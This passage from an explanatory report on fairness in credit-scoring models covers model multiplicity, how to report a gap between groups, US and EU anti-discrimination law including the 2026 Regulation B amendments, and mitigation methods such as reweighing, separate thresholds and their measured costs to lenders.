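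With random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Self-consistency was almost identical across racial groups, and the average gaps in error rates were fairly small. A model can therefore nearly meet a group definition of fairness while many of its individual decisions are arbitrary. In the Adult data, by contrast, predictions varied more between models for men than for women.

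Because of multiplicity, a bank that refuses a loan can't honestly say that its data required the refusal, since another model that is just as good might have approved it. The bank could reply that every threshold leaves some applicants close to it. If one model puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 82% and another at 85%, the models nearly agree, but a threshold of 83.3% leads to opposite decisions. The applicant has a stronger complaint when the scores are far apart, such as 60% and 90%, because the bank then has little idea how risky the applicant is. A bank should therefore check how much an applicant's score varies between models, as well as how often the decision changes.

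Cooper and colleagues suggest making no automatic decision when self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75. In the Adult data, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people this rule set aside, compared with 8% of the rest. A bank could send such cases to a loan officer. But with random forests on COMPAS, the rule would set aside almost half of the people, and a bank might not have enough staff to review that many. Even a decision with high self-consistency can be wrong. If the training data wrongly record members of one group as bad borrowers, all 101 models may reject a reliable applicant from that group.

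### Choosing a less discriminatory model

Multiplicity also gives a bank an opportunity. If several models predict repayment equally well but have different gaps between groups, the bank can choose the one with the smallest gap and give up no accuracy. It then can't defend a larger gap by saying that accurate lending requires it. (A later section explains how the law treats such alternatives.)

The decision trees illustrate this, because a bank that had built the second tree could switch to the first, which passed the fairness test, had almost the same area under the curve and made mistakes that cost less. The Taiwanese results are better evidence because they come from people who weren't in the training data. Giving every card holder the same value for a previous payment made XGBoost pass the fairness test it had failed, and lowered the area under the curve only from 0.770 to 0.767, which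 many banks would consider a small loss.

A bank that chooses the model with the smallest measured fairness gap may choose one that was just lucky. Suppose it tests 20 models on 300 German Credit borrowers, and all 20 have the same real gap in true positive rates between groups. If the models' measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 14 percentage points below the real one. Models tested on the same people share much of their error, so the actual difference would be smaller, but the chosen model would still tend to look fairer than it is. The bank can check by measuring that model's gap again on new people.

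The search also takes longer when one group is small. The procedure by which Kher and colleagues choose between classifiers gives each one a value equal to

accuracy − λ × gap − cost of using it

where λ is how much the bank cares about the gap compared with accuracy. They prove an upper limit on how much value the procedure loses while it learns which classifier is best. The parts of the limit that dominate when fairness matters a great deal grow in proportion to 1/π, where π is the smaller group's share of the population. For borrowers aged 25 or under in German Credit, 1/π is about 5. For clients outside the 25–60 range in the older version of Bank Marketing, it is about 23. This is a worst-case guarantee and not a forecast, but it suggests that protecting small groups takes much more data.

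Having more models to choose from can't remove the conflict between fairness definitions, so the bank still has to decide which gap to reduce.

### What a report of a gap should contain

Many published results lack the information readers need to judge them. Simson and colleagues reviewed 262 prediction experiments and found that half didn't clearly describe which columns the model used. In 9%, readers couldn't tell how the researchers handled protected attributes. Only 39% of the 280 dataset uses they reviewed came with code.

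A credible report of a gap should include:

- The version of the dataset, the outcome, the columns the model used, any rows the researcher removed and the exact boundaries of each group, preferably with the code.
- The number of people behind each rate. For true positive rates, this means the number in each group who had the positive outcome, not just the size of the test set.
- The size and direction of the gap, with a confidence interval. A p-value alone doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to matter, or whether the sample was too small to detect one.
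- Results from many training runs, with some on a fixed test set, so that readers can distinguish chance in training from chance in testing.
- Results for other reasonable group boundaries and ways of preparing the data.
- The number of models and fixes the researcher tried, how they chose between them, and the final model's gap on people who played no part in that choice.
- The share of people whose decision changes when the researcher trains the model again, separately for each group.

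For the example at the start of this section, the main result might read: "Among 300 test borrowers from South German Credit, the model accepted 25 of 33 reliable borrowers aged 25 or under and 150 of 177 reliable older ones. The gap is 9 percentage points in favour of older borrowers, with a 95% interval from 7 points in favour of younger borrowers to 25 points in favour of older ones." A reader would see that this test can't show whether the model is fair to young borrowers.

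## What anti-discrimination law allows

Even a large, well-measured gap between two groups may be legal. Courts distinguish disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that burdens one group without sufficient justification). European law has similar categories, called direct and indirect discrimination.

### One scoring model, two kinds of discrimination

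The logistic regression that scored Alice in the first section could lead to either kind of discrimination. It used a code for sex and marital status, and a different code could have raised her score from 88% to about 90%. A lender with a threshold of 89% would refuse Alice but accept an applicant who differed from her only in that code. This is disparate treatment, even if the lender has nothing against her and the code's weight in the model reflects real differences in repayment.

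Suppose the lender deletes the code and retrains the model, which now accepts 80% of men and 60% of women, mainly because fewer women have a telephone line in their own name. The model no longer uses anyone's sex, so a woman who complains has to rely on disparate impact. In American law, such a claim traditionally has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice falls disproportionately on a protected group.
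2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The practice is still illegal if a less harmful one would meet that need about as well.

The telephone column might fail at the third step. When Hurlin and colleagues' decision tree treated everyone as having no telephone, it passed the test for equal acceptance rates and ranked borrowers almost as well as before. The groups weren't really men and women, so this result only illustrates the reasoning. A lender could defend the savings column more easily, because it predicts repayment better.

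If the lender had instead added the telephone column in order to refuse women, that would again be disparate treatment. The model and its decisions could be identical in both cases, and only the lender's reason would differ.

The two rules can conflict. Deleting the column for sex avoids disparate treatment but may leave the gap between men and women in place. Setting a lower threshold for women (covered in the next section) would reduce the gap by treating men and women differently. Neither rule matches a definition of fairness from the earlier sections. A disparate-impact claim often starts from unequal acceptance rates, which violate independence, but the lender may justify them.

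### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The main American law on credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and those who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The act covers only credit, so it does not apply to a bank's choice of whom to call about a term deposit, as in the Bank Marketing dataset.

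The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The latest amendments, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), kept the list of protected attributes and an unusual exception for age. A scoring system may use age as a predictor if it is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. It may not use any other protected attribute as a variable.

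Regulation B defines elderly as 62 or over. A lender that scores age must give an elderly applicant's age a value at least as favourable as its experience warrants and at least as favourable as the value it gives any younger age group. The loan officers' scale in German Credit gave one point to borrowers aged 25 or under and five to those aged 60 to 64. An American lender whose data supported that scale could give those youngest borrowers one point, but it would have to give a 70-year-old at least five, because 60- and 61-year-olds get five and don't count as elderly.

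Most fairness papers on German Credit treat borrowers aged 25 or under as the group to protect. US credit law allows a sound scoring system to give applicants lower scores for being young, so a gap these papers present as discrimination may be legal under that law even when the model uses age directly.

A lender couldn't rely on German Credit to meet the standard for soundness, because the applicants in the data must come from a reasonably recent period. The lender must also keep checking that the system still predicts risk. For example, the CFPB suggests calculating the delinquency rate in each range of scores, which is close to the calibration check described earlier. A lender may start with a system built on other lenders' data, but must validate it on its own borrowers when it has enough information.

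### The 2026 rule

The amendments to Regulation B, published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21, removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, which had been in the rules since 1977. According to the new text, ECOA does not provide for this test. A neutral criterion can now violate Regulation B only if it works as a proxy for a protected attribute and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

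The Bureau's argument is mainly about wording:

1. In its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision on housing, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions, and when this reading fits the law's purpose.
2. Employment law has such text, because it bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers. So does the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home.
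3. ECOA only makes it illegal to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected attribute, and the Bureau finds nothing in the Act that refers to effects.
4. Congressional committee reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test, but they can't supply words that the law lacks.

Critics reply that "on the basis of" can refer to effects. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, notes that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying ECOA. Critics also cite the Act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional and so seems to assume that some are not. The Bureau answers that this could refer to degrees of intention, such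 as recklessness.

The strongest objection to the Bureau's reading of ECOA is that the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans covers disparate impact, even though that section, like ECOA, has no wording about effects. The Bureau responds that other parts of the Fair Housing Act do refer to effects, and that the home loan section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than protected attributes, which would be pointless if only disparate treatment were illegal. ECOA's exemptions, such as the one for age, permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment. The laws do differ here, but the Court said little about why the home loan section covers disparate impact, so its decision doesn't settle how to read ECOA.

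Lower courts also haven't settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding the question.

The Bureau fears that lenders worried about disparate-impact claims will balance their results by race or sex, which could be unconstitutional. Opponents of the rule replied that it gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that approving one applicant doesn't require refusing another. They also argued that disparate impact matters most for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the evidence against lenders will now be emails and other documents that show intentional bias. There would be no such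 documents if a model had learned from past loans to use the telephone column.

The word "advantaging" in the new text may also create a problem. An earlier section suggested that a bank with several equally accurate models should choose the one with the smallest gap. If the bank replaced the telephone column so that more women would qualify, a man who was refused might argue that the new column was a proxy designed to favour women. The bank could reply that it had only removed an unnecessary barrier, but the rule doesn't define the difference between removing a barrier and favouring a group.

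### Advertising and special programmes

The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. Previously, the ban covered statements that would discourage a reasonable person on a protected basis, and the official commentary extended it to "acts or practices". It now covers only words and images directed at applicants or possible applicants, and only when the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected attribute. Telling a retired man not to bother applying is still illegal. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging people who didn't receive the message.

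If one of the marketing models discussed earlier sent credit card offers mostly to men, the women it skipped would have received no statement, so they could hardly claim that one had discouraged them. NCLC expects more lenders to select audiences for their best products in ways that leave out protected groups. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office review, reports that the Bureau acknowledged that some consumers may face reduced legal protection, less access to marketing or branches, or greater barriers to credit.

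The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders reserve loans for groups that would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. They may still use age or marital status, but they need evidence for each borrower that, without the programme, this characteristic would have prevented the borrower from getting the loan.

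### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. Two of the plaintiffs are companies. One supplies statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and the other develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so lenders will probably operate under the new rule for some time. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the Bureau.

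The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The suit challenges the changes to disparate impact, discouragement and special programmes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the Bureau's reading, since courts have the final say on what a law means. But ECOA protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down, so a claim about decisions made under the new rule could fail for that reason alone.

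### What remains in American law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages and other home-related loans. The federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but NCLC points out that the repeal wouldn't undo the Supreme Court's reading of the Act. The Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and families with children, but not age or marital status, the attributes researchers most often study in German Credit and Bank Marketing.

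Federal agencies are also unlikely to bring many cases. Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims too.

State law is therefore more important than before, especially for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Every state except Mississippi has a law on credit discrimination, though not all of them clearly cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

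In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending, among other things. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026, arguing that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled on the case when Romero wrote, the day after the filing.

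The association objects that a challenger may use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. If the association is right, a gap as uncertain as the one among 300 test borrowers in an earlier section might be enough to start a case. The association also objects that at the third step of the test, the lender, not the challenger, has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

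### European rules on sex, age and nationality

European Union law still covers both kinds of discrimination, but its protection varies by attribute. Directive 2004/113 bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in services offered to the public, including loans. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices when the data supported it. Likewise, a lender that found men defaulting more often, as in the Taiwanese data, couldn't use that fact to give men lower scores.

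Age has weaker protection. The EU bans age discrimination in employment. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive extending the ban to services, but by 2025 it still lacked the unanimous support it needed from national governments. Some national laws do cover services. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited a lender from scoring applicants by age, sex, native language and place of residence. The man who complained would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

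The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 closes much of the gap for consumer loans. It bans discrimination against legal residents of the EU based on nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and sex. Member states had to apply its provisions from November 20, 2026. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them, and a dispute over an age variable would probably depend on what counts as an objective criterion. A default rate of 42% among young borrowers might qualify, but only if the data were recent and the lender had no better way to measure the risk.

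The Charter doesn't name marital status, although its list of protected grounds is open-ended. Some national laws, such as those of France and Belgium, protect it. Using marital status could also be indirect sex discrimination if it put women at a particular disadvantage and the lender couldn't justify it.

### Automated scores and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions.

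The ruling doesn't ban automated scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, applicants must be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. A bank can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data.

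The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers will have to examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight, and lenders will have to assess the effects on people's rights before using one. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify which of independence, separation and sufficiency to use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

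The category doesn't include models that choose whom to call about a savings product, though the GDPR lets anyone opt out of direct marketing and the profiling used for it. The AI Act might not even cover some credit models, such as the one that scored Alice, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that some traditional uses of logistic regression don't count as AI.

### Using a column and collecting it for an audit

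A lender may be allowed to record an attribute for an audit even if it can't use that attribute in a score. The table summarizes the general rules for consumer loans.

| | US: use in a score | US: collect for an audit | EU: use in a score | EU: collect for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | Yes, for a self-test; mortgage lenders must ask | No | Yes, with a legal basis under the GDPR |
| Age | Yes, in a sound system that doesn't penalise people aged 62 or over | Yes | Only with an objective justification | Yes, with a legal basis |
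| Marital status | No | Not for most individual unsecured loans; mortgage lenders must ask | Depends on national law and the effect on each sex | Yes, with a legal basis |
| Nationality | Not national origin; immigration status if it affects the lender's ability to recover the debt | National origin only for a self-test; immigration status may be on the application | Not for legal residents, unless objective criteria justify different conditions | Yes, with a legal basis |

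In the United States, a lender running a self-test, a study designed to check its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), may ask applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but must tell them that answering is voluntary. This exception doesn't include marital status. For an ordinary unsecured loan to one person, a lender can generally ask about marital status only if state law treats a couple's property as shared. In other states, it can't use marital status or collect it to check whether married and unmarried applicants get different results.

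### Measuring a gap without the data

These limits help protect against disparate treatment, because a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's religion can't hold it against them. But they also stop the lender from discovering that a neutral rule excludes people of that religion. Mortgages are the main American exception, which explains why so many studies of race in lending use mortgage applications.

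The 2026 rule probably makes voluntary audits riskier. If ECOA bans only disparate treatment, a lender may find it harder to argue that a study of unequal results tests compliance with ECOA, although a large gap can still suggest intentional discrimination. The CFPB also reasons that asking about marital status or age without a permitted purpose is direct evidence that the lender may have considered that information. A lender could therefore create evidence against itself by collecting such data to check whether its lending is fair.

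Many lenders estimate the attribute instead of asking, for example by guessing sex from first names. Some supporters of the rule wanted the Bureau to confirm that this is still lawful. The Bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved.

Guessing applicants' sex also distorts the measured gap in acceptance rates. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants and accepts 70% of the men and 60% of the women. If it guesses sex correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to acceptance, the acceptance rate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69% for those it labels as men and 61% for those it labels as women. The gap then appears to be 8 percentage points instead of 10. If the guesses were correct 75% of the time, it would appear to be only 5 points.

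Official data on business loans are becoming less detailed too. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a second rule, dated May 1, 2026, that cut what lenders must report about small-business credit. They no longer have to report prices or reasons for refusals, and the remaining data on race and ethnicity use broader categories. Analysts will find it harder to tell whether lenders found different problems in groups with different refusal rates.

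European lenders face fewer obstacles to collecting the attributes in the table, because the GDPR treats sex, age, marital status and nationality as ordinary personal data. A bank still needs a legal basis and may collect only what the audit requires. German banks already record customers' dates of birth and nationalities under anti-money-laundering law, but reusing those records for an audit would need its own justification.

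The GDPR has stricter rules for data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act permits the makers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, avoid passing the data to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using such data to assess creditworthiness, so a European bank could use ethnicity to test a credit score for bias but not to calculate the score.

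## Remedies and what they achieve

A bank can try to reduce a gap between groups by changing the training data, the way the model learns, or the rule that turns scores into decisions. Many of these methods, though they work differently, lead the bank to accept people from one group at a lower chance of repayment than people from another.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing, which Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed in 2009, leaves every row as it is but makes some rows count more than others. Each person gets the weight

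weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the share of people who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1.

In the newer version of Bank Marketing, 1,978 clients are under 25 or over 60, and 670 of them (33.9%) subscribed. Of the 39,210 clients aged 25 to 60, 3,970 (10.1%) subscribed. If age made no difference, the smaller group would have 1,978 × 4,640 / 41,188 = 223 subscribers, so each of its 670 subscribers gets a weight of 223 / 670, or 0.33.

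| | Subscribed | Did not subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 or over 60 | 670 people, weight 0.33 | 1,308 people, weight 1.34 |
| 25 to 60 | 3,970 people, weight 1.11 | 35,240 people, weight 0.99 |

With these weights, 11.3% of each group subscribes, so age alone no longer predicts the outcome. The method achieves this by giving each subscriber in the smaller group a weight of one third. A bank that trained on the weighted data would call fewer students and pensioners, which makes sense only if the calls are a burden, because these clients are the most likely to want a deposit.

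In German Credit the weights favour the smaller group, borrowers aged 25 or under. Reliable borrowers in this group get a weight of 1.21 and unreliable ones 0.71, compared with 0.96 and 1.10 for older borrowers. If age is an input to the model and the model fits the weighted data well, the weights multiply the predicted odds of repayment by 1.21 / 0.71 = 1.70 for young applicants and by 0.87 for older ones. A young applicant with a true 75% chance of repaying gets a score of 84%, and an older applicant with the same chance gets 72%. A bank that requires a score of 80% would lend to young applicants with a true chance above 70% and to older ones with a true chance above 82%.

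If the model can't see age, the weights can act only through proxies such as time in a job. Reweighing also doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates, because two groups with the same average score can have different shares above the threshold. (Readers who learn the method from Kozodoi and colleagues should note a slip in their worked example, where 0.18 / 0.12 comes out as 0.9 instead of 1.5.)

### Penalising gaps during training

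Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the outcomes. A bank can add a penalty for unequal treatment:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness

A larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy for a smaller gap. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, provide software for many versions of this penalty. One version calculates, for each group,

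|group's rate / overall rate − 1|

where the rate can be the acceptance rate, the true positive rate or the positive predictive value. If a model accepts 57.9% of young applicants and 70% of all applicants, the figure for the young is 0.17. Dividing by the overall rate closes a loophole. Without it, a model could halve the gap by accepting half as many people from every group.

Training improves a model in small steps, so it doesn't work well with yes-or-no decisions, which a tiny change in a score usually leaves unchanged. Many fairness penalties therefore compare groups' average scores instead, but this can miss a large gap in decisions. Suppose every young applicant scores 70%, while half of the older applicants score 50% and the other half 90%. Both groups average 70%, but a threshold of 80% excludes all of the young applicants and only half of the older ones.

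*FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) compares the whole distribution of scores between groups. Its penalty, the Wasserstein distance, ranks each group's scores from lowest to highest and averages the differences between people at the same position. If three young applicants score 50%, 60% and 70% and three older ones score 60%, 75% and 90%, the differences are 10, 15 and 20 points, so the distance is 15 points. To pursue separation, the penalty adds the distance between the groups among people who repaid to the distance between them among people who defaulted.

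The reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, limits the gap without changing the learning algorithm. It turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs with different weights.

1. The analyst sets a limit, for example that acceptance rates may differ by at most 2 percentage points.
2. An ordinary algorithm trains a classifier.
3. If the classifier accepts too few young applicants, the method introduces a reward for accepting a young applicant and a charge for accepting an older one.
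4. It converts the reward and the charge into weights, and the algorithm trains again.
5. It keeps adjusting the reward until the limit holds. The final rule picks at random among the classifiers from the earlier rounds, using some more often than others.

If every wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and accepting a young applicant earns a reward of 0.3, refusing a reliable young applicant is 1.3 worse than accepting them, and accepting an unreliable one is 0.7 worse than refusing them. These differences become the training weights. German Credit has about four times as many older applicants as young ones, so a penalty of 0.07 for accepting each older applicant balances the reward. Their weights are therefore 0.93 if reliable and 1.07 if unreliable. These weights resemble those from reweighing, but reweighing calculates its weights once from the data, while the reductions approach checks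 the resulting decisions, adjusts the weights and retrains the classifier.

A drawback is that two identical applicants can get different decisions if the rule picks different classifiers for them. Grid search, a simpler version, trains one classifier for each of several rewards and keeps the best.

### Separate thresholds

A bank can also leave the classifier alone and use a different threshold for each group. If it cares about a single rate, such as the acceptance rate, this is hard to beat. If a rule accepts a young applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and refuses another young applicant with an 80% chance, swapping the two decisions earns the bank more money without changing the acceptance rate of the young. The best rule for any given acceptance rate therefore accepts the people in the group who are most likely to repay, as a threshold does.

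Wilms and Heitz use a general form of this argument to show that the best possible trade-off between profit and a single fairness measure depends on how repayment probabilities are distributed within each group, not on the method that produces the decisions. They compared separate thresholds for each group with a training-time method on the Adult income data. The thresholds were more accurate at the same gap in selection rates. They were also more accurate when neither method tried to reduce the gap. Both groups had the same threshold in that case, so the advantage can't have come from using the protected attribute.

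Thresholds are also easy to introduce. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a bank needs only the scores to do so, whereas replacing a scorecard may require a regulator's approval. But lenders adjust their thresholds as their capacity and appetite for risk change. Medina-Olivares and colleagues warn that a correction made for one threshold may fail at another, so they penalise the whole distribution of scores during training.

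Some methods are equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group. Reject option classification, for example, accepts people from the disadvantaged group whose scores are close to 50% and refuses everyone else with scores in that range. If the range runs from 40% to 60%, the threshold is 40% for the disadvantaged group and 60% for everyone else.

### Why separation can require a lottery

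Separation is harder to achieve because two error rates must each be equal across groups. The made-up classifier from the section on calibration gave German Credit's borrowers a score of either 80% or 40%, and the bank lent to everyone with the higher score. No pair of thresholds, one for each group, equalizes both error rates across the groups unless the bank lends to everybody or nobody.

A lottery makes this possible. The bank lends to all 85 young applicants with a score of 80% and to 40 of the 105 with a score of 40%, chosen at random. Among the 665 older applicants with a score of 80%, it lends to 563 chosen at random and refuses the other 102.

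| | Before: 25 or under | Before: over 25 | After: 25 or under | After: over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 68 | 532 | 84 | 450 |
| Accepted, did not repay | 17 | 133 | 41 | 113 |
| True positive rate | 62% | 90% | 76% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 60% | 51% | 51% |

If a repaid loan earns 100 DM and a default costs 150 DM, achieving separation lowers the bank's profit by 19%, from 37,500 DM to 30,300 DM. No other way of achieving it would be more profitable with these scores and amounts.

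Real classifiers give many scores, so a bank has more thresholds to choose from and may not need a lottery. If the two groups' ROC curves cross, the bank can give both groups the same error rates by using the thresholds at the crossing point, although that point may be unprofitable. If one group's curve is higher everywhere, the classifier is better at telling reliable and unreliable people apart in that group. The bank then has to add enough randomness to that group's decisions to make them as inaccurate as the other group's.

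### What eight methods cost lenders

Kozodoi and colleagues ran the best-known test of these methods in lending, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. Their seven datasets range from German Credit to a set of 307,511 applications received by the consumer lender Home Credit. They trained ordinary models on 60% of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and measured how eight mitigation methods changed the results.

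Profit in this study means profit per euro lent. A repaid loan earns 26.6 cents. A default costs nothing in 55% of cases, the whole loan in 10%, and part of the loan in the rest, with an average loss of 27.5 cents across all defaults. The table shows the average change from the ordinary models, so a negative number in the last two columns means a smaller gap.

| Method | Stage | Profit | Gap in acceptance rates | Separation gap |
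|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Before training | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Before training | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | During training | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | During training | −14% | −9% | −3% |
| Meta fair algorithm | During training | −7% | +7% | +21% |
| Reject option classification | After training | −31% | −75% | −75% |
| Equalized odds processor | After training | −60% | −26% | +11% |
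| Platt scaling by group | After training | −27% | +85% | +108% |

The disparate impact remover changes the columns so that a person's group can't be inferred from them, while keeping each group's members in the same order. The prejudice remover penalises any statistical link between group and prediction. Adversarial debiasing trains one neural network to predict repayment and another to predict the applicant's group from the first network's output, and penalises the first network when the second succeeds. Platt scaling by group recalibrates scores, so it should not be expected to equalise acceptance rates.

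Large reductions in the gaps came with large losses of profit, and the method that lost the least profit did little to narrow them. The equalized odds processor is designed to improve separation, yet it made separation worse and eliminated more than half of the profit. One possible reason is that it learns its adjustments from a validation sample, where a small group's error rates are very uncertain.

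Kozodoi and colleagues then looked for the best compromises between profit and fairness among all their models. Reducing the separation gap to below 0.2 cost less than one cent per euro lent, or 4.9% of profit on average, while eliminating it cost more than 35% of profit. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost.

That conclusion is plausible, but its standard for "reasonable" is too lenient. A gap of 0.2 means that error rates differ by 20 percentage points on average, which is more than default rates differ between young and older borrowers in German Credit. The best compromises were also chosen by their results on the test data, so some of them probably scored well by chance.

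The profit formula errs in the other direction. It subtracts the interest a bank misses when it refuses a reliable applicant, although the bank's income already excludes that interest. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow €1. If a model accepts 60 reliable people and 10 unreliable ones, the bank earns €13.20. If a fairer model accepts 55 reliable people and the same 10 unreliable ones, the bank earns €11.90, which is 10% less. Under the study's formula, profit would fall by 25%. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate what a bank would lose.

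### A cheaper result, and why to doubt it

Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, found that some of the same methods reduced accuracy much less. The study tested 12 methods on German Credit and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reliable and unreliable borrowers whom the model classifies correctly, so a model that accepts everyone scores 50%.

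| | German Credit: acceptance gap | German Credit: balanced accuracy | Romanian loans: acceptance gap | Romanian loans: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 25.6 points | 71.2% | 59.1 points | 77.6% |
| Reweighing | 14.0 points | 70.4% | 12.7 points | 76.4% |
| Reject option classification | 4.0 points | 71.1% | 1.0 points | 71.4% |
| Disparate impact remover | 14.8 points | 67.4% | 3.5 points | 50.7% |

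Reweighing removed more than three quarters of the Romanian gap and lowered balanced accuracy by about one percentage point. The disparate impact remover reduced the gap further and met all five of Moldovan's fairness standards. But its balanced accuracy was 50.7%, so it hardly distinguished good borrowers from bad ones, and a model that accepts nearly everyone will treat groups about equally regardless of how well it predicts.

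Moldovan also reports that reweighing left profit almost unchanged, whereas the earlier study found a 23% loss. These profit figures are unreliable. Under the printed formula, a model with a balanced accuracy of 71.2% could score at most 0.144, but the table lists 0.157. The accuracy figures are better evidence that reweighing can be done with little loss of performance, at least on these two datasets.

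Fairness may appear to require little loss of accuracy on German Credit simply because the dataset is small. When Kingsman imposed the three fairness conditions, accuracy fell by about 24% on Bank Marketing but only slightly on German Credit. When Kingsman repeated the Bank Marketing experiment with a sample of 2,059 clients, the loss shrank to about 11%. The experiment keeps the most accurate model whose measured gaps are within the limit. With fewer people, more models will meet the limit by chance, so the loss of accuracy appears smaller, but the fairness may disappear when the bank tests the model on new applicants.

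### No method works everywhere

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison by number of datasets. It introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares them consistently. Combining each dataset with its protected attributes gave 136 scenarios. The study ran seven mitigation methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each scenario, with five different splits into training and test data, which gave 5,440 models. The mitigation methods included group thresholds, grid search, adversarial debiasing and the disparate impact remover.

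Many of the changes in fairness and performance were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues describe the methods as ineffective in those cases, which is a little harsh where there was no gap to remove. When the methods made a larger difference, the fairer model was often less accurate.

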